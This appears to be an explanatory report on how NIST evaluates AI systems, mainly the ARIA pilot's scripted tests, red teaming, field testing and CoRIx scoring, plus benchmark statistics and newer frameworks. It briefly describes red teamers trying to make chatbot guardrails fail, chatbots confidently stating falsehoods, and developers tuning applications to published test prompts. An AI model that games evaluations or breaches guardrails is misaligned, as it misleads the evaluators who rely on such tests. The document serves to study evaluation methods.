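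People still have to write an agent's instructions and decide whether to accept the result. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often made that decision badly. Automatic scoring can also miss what users care about. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, whether the database ended in the right state had little to do with how people rated the service. For an agent, it may make more sense to test people on giving instructions and checking finished work than to have them sit through the whole task.

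### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and uplift studies

NIST's work in 2026 covers both kinds of test. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-3, a February publication that separates two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates how well it would do on a larger population of similar questions.

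Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on those questions is 80%, and the only uncertainty is whether it would answer them the same way again. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04. The model's accuracy on that population could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Another model that got 84% on a different sample might be no better.

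The publication recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate this uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the log-odds of a right answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. This helps to show whether a system scored well because it was good or because the questions were easy. But even a more precise estimate still applies to a larger population of questions, not users.

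NIST seems to accept this limit. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices. Executive Gov reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for evaluations with a human in the loop. In July NIST added the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If NIST withholds the data, developers will find it harder to train a model on the test questions, a common cause of misleadingly high scores.

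NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The agency published the draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Experiments with people are therefore still on NIST's agenda, despite the cuts to its consortium's list of expertise. NIST has pointed out elsewhere that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline, and these experiments could also help with that. Without a baseline, a high score for people using AI does not show how much the AI contributed.

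### Which claims can each test support?

The differences are easiest to see for a single product, such as a chatbot that advises parents on painkillers.

| Test | A claim it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The chatbot gives the right dose for 98% of questions like these. | What it answers when parents ask in their own words, and what they do then |
| Simulated users | A version that asks for the child's weight looks better and is worth testing on people. | How often real parents would get the dose right |
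| Uplift study | Parents in a trial chose the right dose more often with the chatbot than without it. | Whether the same is true at home or with a newer model |
| Field testing | Parents using the chatbot for an ordinary task often do not check the packet. | Whether they would have done better without it, unless there is a comparison group |
| Records after release | Overdoses fell in the months after the chatbot came out. | Whether the chatbot was the reason |

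For a product like this, a bad benchmark result is more useful than a good one. If the chatbot gets a third of the doses wrong when the questions are complete, its developer can tell that it isn't ready without running a trial with parents. If it scores 98%, the developer has good reason to run the trial but still can't predict the result. Testing the parents separately would not solve this. Chang and colleagues used people's accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy alone to predict how the two would do together on each question, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the real results.

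## How does ARIA test people and AI together, and what did its pilot find?

NIST launched ARIA on 28 May 2024. Reva Schwartz, who led the program, said in the announcement that measuring the impact of AI takes more than checking how well a model works in a laboratory. ARIA would also examine what happens when people use AI regularly in realistic settings.

The first round was a pilot, ARIA 0.1, limited to chatbots built on large language models. Developers chose whether to submit an application. NIST (2024) described the program as research to help evaluators improve their methods, and said the agency does not test products or pick which systems to evaluate.

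*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) scheduled the pilot's testing for September and October 2024 and the first full evaluation for spring 2025. NIST did not publish its report on the pilot until November 2025, and it does not appear to have published results from a full evaluation. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

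### Three stand-in tasks

NIST did not want to use real personal data in its tests, so it designed three harmless tasks that resemble more serious situations. Developers could enter an application for one or more of them.

In TV Spoilers, the application has to discuss a television series without revealing parts of the plot that the user doesn't want to know. Spoilers stand in for protected information, such as private data, trade secrets or instructions for making something dangerous. In Meal Planner, the application has to suggest food that fits the user's diet, allergies and preferences. The risk is that an AI system serves some groups of people worse than others. In Pathfinder, a travel-planning task, the risk is that the application confidently states something false. One example in the plan is a chatbot that tells a user the flight from Los Angeles to Sydney takes three hours.

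Each task has a guardrail, a rule for what the application must withhold and what it must provide. The guardrail fails if the application releases forbidden content or withholds permitted content, so a chatbot can't pass the TV Spoilers task by refusing to talk about television.

### One application, three kinds of test

If a company submits a meal planner, it gives NIST access over the internet, and NIST connects the planner to a standard chat window so that testers can't tell whose product they are using.

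In model testing, the first stage, NIST runs a short script to check that the application does what its developer claims. The pilot's script for this task had eight prompts, including a question about how to make July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with celiac disease. In red teaming, people then try to make the guardrail fail by getting the application to recommend food that the user can't eat or to withhold a reasonable answer.

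In field testing, people first chat with an application about any topic they like. They then plan a meal around their own diet or preferences, and stop when they feel they have the information they need.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes how trained annotators assess the conversations from all three levels. NIST does not tell annotators which level a conversation came from, although an attack is often easy to recognise. They first decide whether the guardrail failed. If it did, they also assess the content, the application's style and how the conversation developed. If it did not, they assess only how useful the answers were. They must judge what is in the text, not guess what the user thought or intended.

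Red teamers and field testers also complete questionnaires. Field testers rate the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate. They also say how much they agree that they trust the application and can rely on it, and how likely they are to cook the meal or use the application again.

Evaluators can compare the annotators' answers with the users' answers. For example, an annotator may find that a recipe contained nuts after the user had mentioned a nut allergy, while the user's questionnaire answers give no sign that the user noticed. The evaluation plan calls this difference between what an application showed people and what they noticed the "exposure-perception gap". Measuring this gap is the part of ARIA closest to NIST's original aim of studying how people make sense of AI.

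### What the annotators recorded

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations, according to NIST (2025). Of these, 964 were risk assessments. When asked whether a guardrail had failed, annotators answered yes 185 times, answered no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In the other 223 cases, they made no decision because of their answer to an earlier question.

These figures count annotations, and more than one annotator could assess the same conversation, so 185 yeses do not mean 185 failed conversations. They also include conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause a failure, so they don't measure how often guardrails fail in ordinary use. NIST separately lists 267 "calibrated" answers to the same question, 49 yes and 218 no. Yeses make up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second, so the two sets don't support a single failure rate.

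The 111 undecided answers make up about 15% of the cases in which annotators reached this question, even though the annotators had training and reference material. Ordinary users have neither, and would probably find some of these failures at least as hard to recognise.

### How a measurement tree works

NIST turns the annotations and questionnaires into scores with the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness is an application's ability to keep working well in different real-world situations and for people with different expectations. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Schwartz and colleagues planned to start with four kinds of risk and build up to ten, but the published pilot scores cover only the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, meaning that it does not do its intended job or does not do it consistently.

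Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call the structure behind CoRIx a measurement tree. The raw data sit at the bottom, and each point higher up summarises the points directly below it using a rule the evaluator chooses. In one of their examples, the data are two pairs of numbers: 1 and 3, and 2 and 2. Taking the mean at every point gives 2 for both pairs and a top score of 2. Taking the maximum instead gives 3 and 2 for the pairs and a top score of 3. Anyone reading a score therefore needs to know the rule as well.

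A CoRIx tree first combines all the answers to each question. It then combines the questions into one score from annotators and one from users, and combines those two into a score for each level of testing. The highest of the three level scores becomes the overall score. (The paper calls the overall score level 1 of the tree, whereas the pilot report calls it level 2.)

NIST converts the answers to numbers from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) so that different questions are on the same scale. A seven-point scale has six steps from best to worst, so a rating one step below the best becomes 10 / 6, or about 1.67.

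### The meal planner's score

NIST has published example scores for three applications, one for each task. The scores are based on 196 sessions, 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The meal planner, which used a fine-tuned open-source model, has the most puzzling result.

Model testing has no questionnaire, so that score comes entirely from annotators' answers to five questions. Annotators answered the same five questions about the field-testing conversations.

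| What annotators assessed | Model testing | Field testing |
|---|---|---|
| Did not operate as claimed | 9.00 | 1.88 |
| Response did not reflect the query | 7.00 | 2.92 |
| Guardrail failed | 5.33 | 2.50 |
| Information was out of date | 4.24 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 1.79 |
| Mean of these five | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The model-testing score is therefore (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30.

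For field testing, the tree also includes two questions about the quality of the content, which raise the annotators' mean from 2.84 to 3.56. The users' scores on five questionnaire items were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, and the tree uses the median, 2.03. Averaging the annotators' and users' scores gives 2.80 for field testing, compared with 3.39 for red teaming.

NIST used the highest of the three scores, 6.30, as the overall score, rather than their mean, 4.16. Using the maximum stops good results in one kind of test from hiding bad results in another. Schwartz and colleagues gave that risk as one reason not to rely on a single overall score.

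The meal planner did much worse with a script than with people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted in model testing. The model may have trouble with automated prompts that it has to answer one at a time. Or the script may poorly imitate how people plan meals.

The first explanation can't account for most of the difference. Annotators answered the same questions and also gave much lower risk scores to the field-testing conversations, as the table shows. If users had overlooked faults, the annotators should have found them.

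The script gives some support to the third explanation. It includes a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", and several prompts begin like replies, with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant". Few people would plan a meal that way. But the model-testing scores come from very few conversations, as Greenberg and colleagues point out, so chance may explain part of the difference. Rerunning the script, and then running a second one based on what field testers typed, would help separate these possibilities.

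The other two applications had different weak points. The travel planner, a proprietary model, did worst in red teaming and scored 2.88 overall. The television application, an open-source model with added guardrails against spoilers, did worst in field testing and scored 4.29 overall. A different level of testing therefore set the overall score for each application. This is consistent with the three levels finding different problems, but with so little data it could also be chance.

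### Did people notice the spoilers?

The television application also shows why the exposure-perception gap is hard to interpret. In field testing, annotators' answers about guardrail failures gave a score of 3.26, but users' answers about whether they had seen spoilers gave a score of 0, which corresponds to strong disagreement.

Users may have seen spoilers without recognising them, since someone who hasn't watched a series can't easily tell whether a detail gives away the plot. But the guardrail also fails when an application withholds harmless information. Some of the failures may have been of this kind, and the questionnaire asked only about spoilers. Annotators and users also answered on different scales, so subtracting one score from the other would not meaningfully measure the gap.

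A better test would ask both groups the same question about the same event. NIST plans something similar. In the pilot, it decided which questions would count towards validity and reliability only after testing ended. When it designs future evaluations, it intends to match questionnaires and annotations to what it wants to measure.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

None of the published scores comes with an estimate of uncertainty. This is more serious because the overall score is the maximum of the scores at the three levels, so random errors tend to raise it. Suppose an application's true score is 4 at all three levels, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The overall score will then average about 4.8. Smaller samples have larger errors, so they raise the overall score further.

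The choice between mean and median can also change the scores. In field testing, the television application's five user scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower the application's field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46. The overall score would then come from red teaming, at 3.55. Greenberg and colleagues make such choices visible, which is an advantage over an unexplained score, but they have not yet shown which choice is right.

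The indicator for low-value information looks doubtful. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. It would be surprising for different models doing different tasks to score so similarly. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the weaknesses that recurred across the pilot, but the indicator may not distinguish between the applications. The pilot produced only 65 annotations about content, and the design had annotators assess content only where they had found a guardrail failure, so these scores probably don't describe a typical conversation.

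The pilot also had only 19 field testers, which is far too few for Meal Planner's purpose. To find out whether an application serves people with food allergies worse than others, evaluators need enough people in both groups. If a third of the 19 had allergies, that would be about six people. In *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) wrote that future field testing might involve several thousand participants, but they expected the pilot to be much smaller. They also planned to recruit the pilot's field testers from volunteers in the federal government, who may use chatbots differently from the public.

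The stand-in tasks also may not represent the risks they are meant to. NIST has used stand-ins successfully in speaker recognition, which it has tested since 1996 on general telephone conversations instead of calls to banks, and the research has contributed to uses such as fraud detection. But a voice has much the same acoustic properties in either kind of call, whereas a developer may protect dangerous information far more carefully than the ending of a sitcom, and users have little reason to double-check an answer about television. Schwartz and colleagues say in the design document that each evaluation will have to establish how well its tasks approximate the real risks.

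ARIA's main limitation for studying reliance is that it does not follow people after the conversation. A field tester who says they are likely to cook a meal may never cook it, or may notice the nuts in the recipe while shopping. The questionnaire item "I can rely on the application" records an attitude, so it measures trust more than reliance. The published example scores exclude that item, as well as the items about trust and intentions.

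Single sessions also cannot show how reliance changes with experience. NIST required applications to start afresh for each session and barred them from adapting to a user across sessions. These rules make tests easier to compare, but they prevent the tests from capturing how someone gradually stops checking a system that is usually right. The plan describes long-term modelling of users as important for later evaluations but beyond ARIA's scope.

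NIST did not offer the pilot's results as a safety certificate, in which these faults would be serious. The evaluation plan states that ARIA is not for "reporting, oversight or certification purposes", and the pilot was intended to try out and establish methods of measurement. Both NIST and Greenberg and colleagues warn against comparing the three applications, which performed different tasks. Even for applications doing the same task, Greenberg and colleagues define one tree as no riskier than another only if each of its scores is equal or lower. With more than 30 scores in a tree, many pairs of applications would be impossible to rank.

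The pilot showed that evaluators can collect scripted tests, attacks and ordinary conversations, assess them with many of the same questions, and trace a surprising overall score back to its causes. It did not establish that the score measures validity and reliability well. NIST's plans include estimating uncertainty and giving some questions more weight than others.

### The red-teaming report that stayed unpublished

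About 40 researchers spent two days in October 2024 red teaming AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise, which NIST ran with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence, as part of ARIA. The teams found 139 new ways to get AI systems to misbehave. It is unclear whether any of these researchers are among the 51 red teamers behind the published CoRIx scores.

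The participants' findings went into a report that was never published. WIRED described it in August 2025 in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report documented the vulnerabilities they had found and was never published. The Decoder gives political pressure as the reported reason. The participant only hints at this, noting that it was January 2025, the month Trump returned to office. The first-hand evidence that the report exists is therefore good, but the evidence about why it wasn't published is weaker.

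The count of 139 does not measure how vulnerable the systems were, because that depends on how many attempts the teams made and how serious each failure was. The full report might have included this information, but it is unavailable, which seems inconsistent with NIST's 2024 statement that it makes its evaluation results public.

### From running tests to helping others run them

NIST's more recent documents are for organisations that want to run their own evaluations. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST dates 18 September 2026, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. Five of its seven authors also worked on *Branching Out*. Another author, Mark Przybocki of NIST, said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red teaming and field testing can reveal effects nobody knew about beforehand.

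NIST published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on 7 August and took comments on it until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework covers many types of AI, including agents and older statistical models. Each organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives rather than following a fixed list of tests, and uses what NIST calls Events and Tools to produce data on what it wants to measure.

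*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A hospital, for example, might start by deciding that it wants fewer dosing errors. It would then choose measurements and build tests for them, run the tests, and consider what the results mean for its own wards. Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, welcomes this flexibility because organisations can easily become good at completing assessments without learning whether they assessed the right risk.

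The same flexibility means that an organisation could plan an assessment without users. According to Marks, the draft does recommend combining several methods and recognises the importance of real-world testing. It also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. ARIA's model testing has this weakness because NIST has published all 16 of the pilot's scripted prompts, and a developer could tune an application to answer them. Preparing for whatever a field tester decides to type would be much harder.
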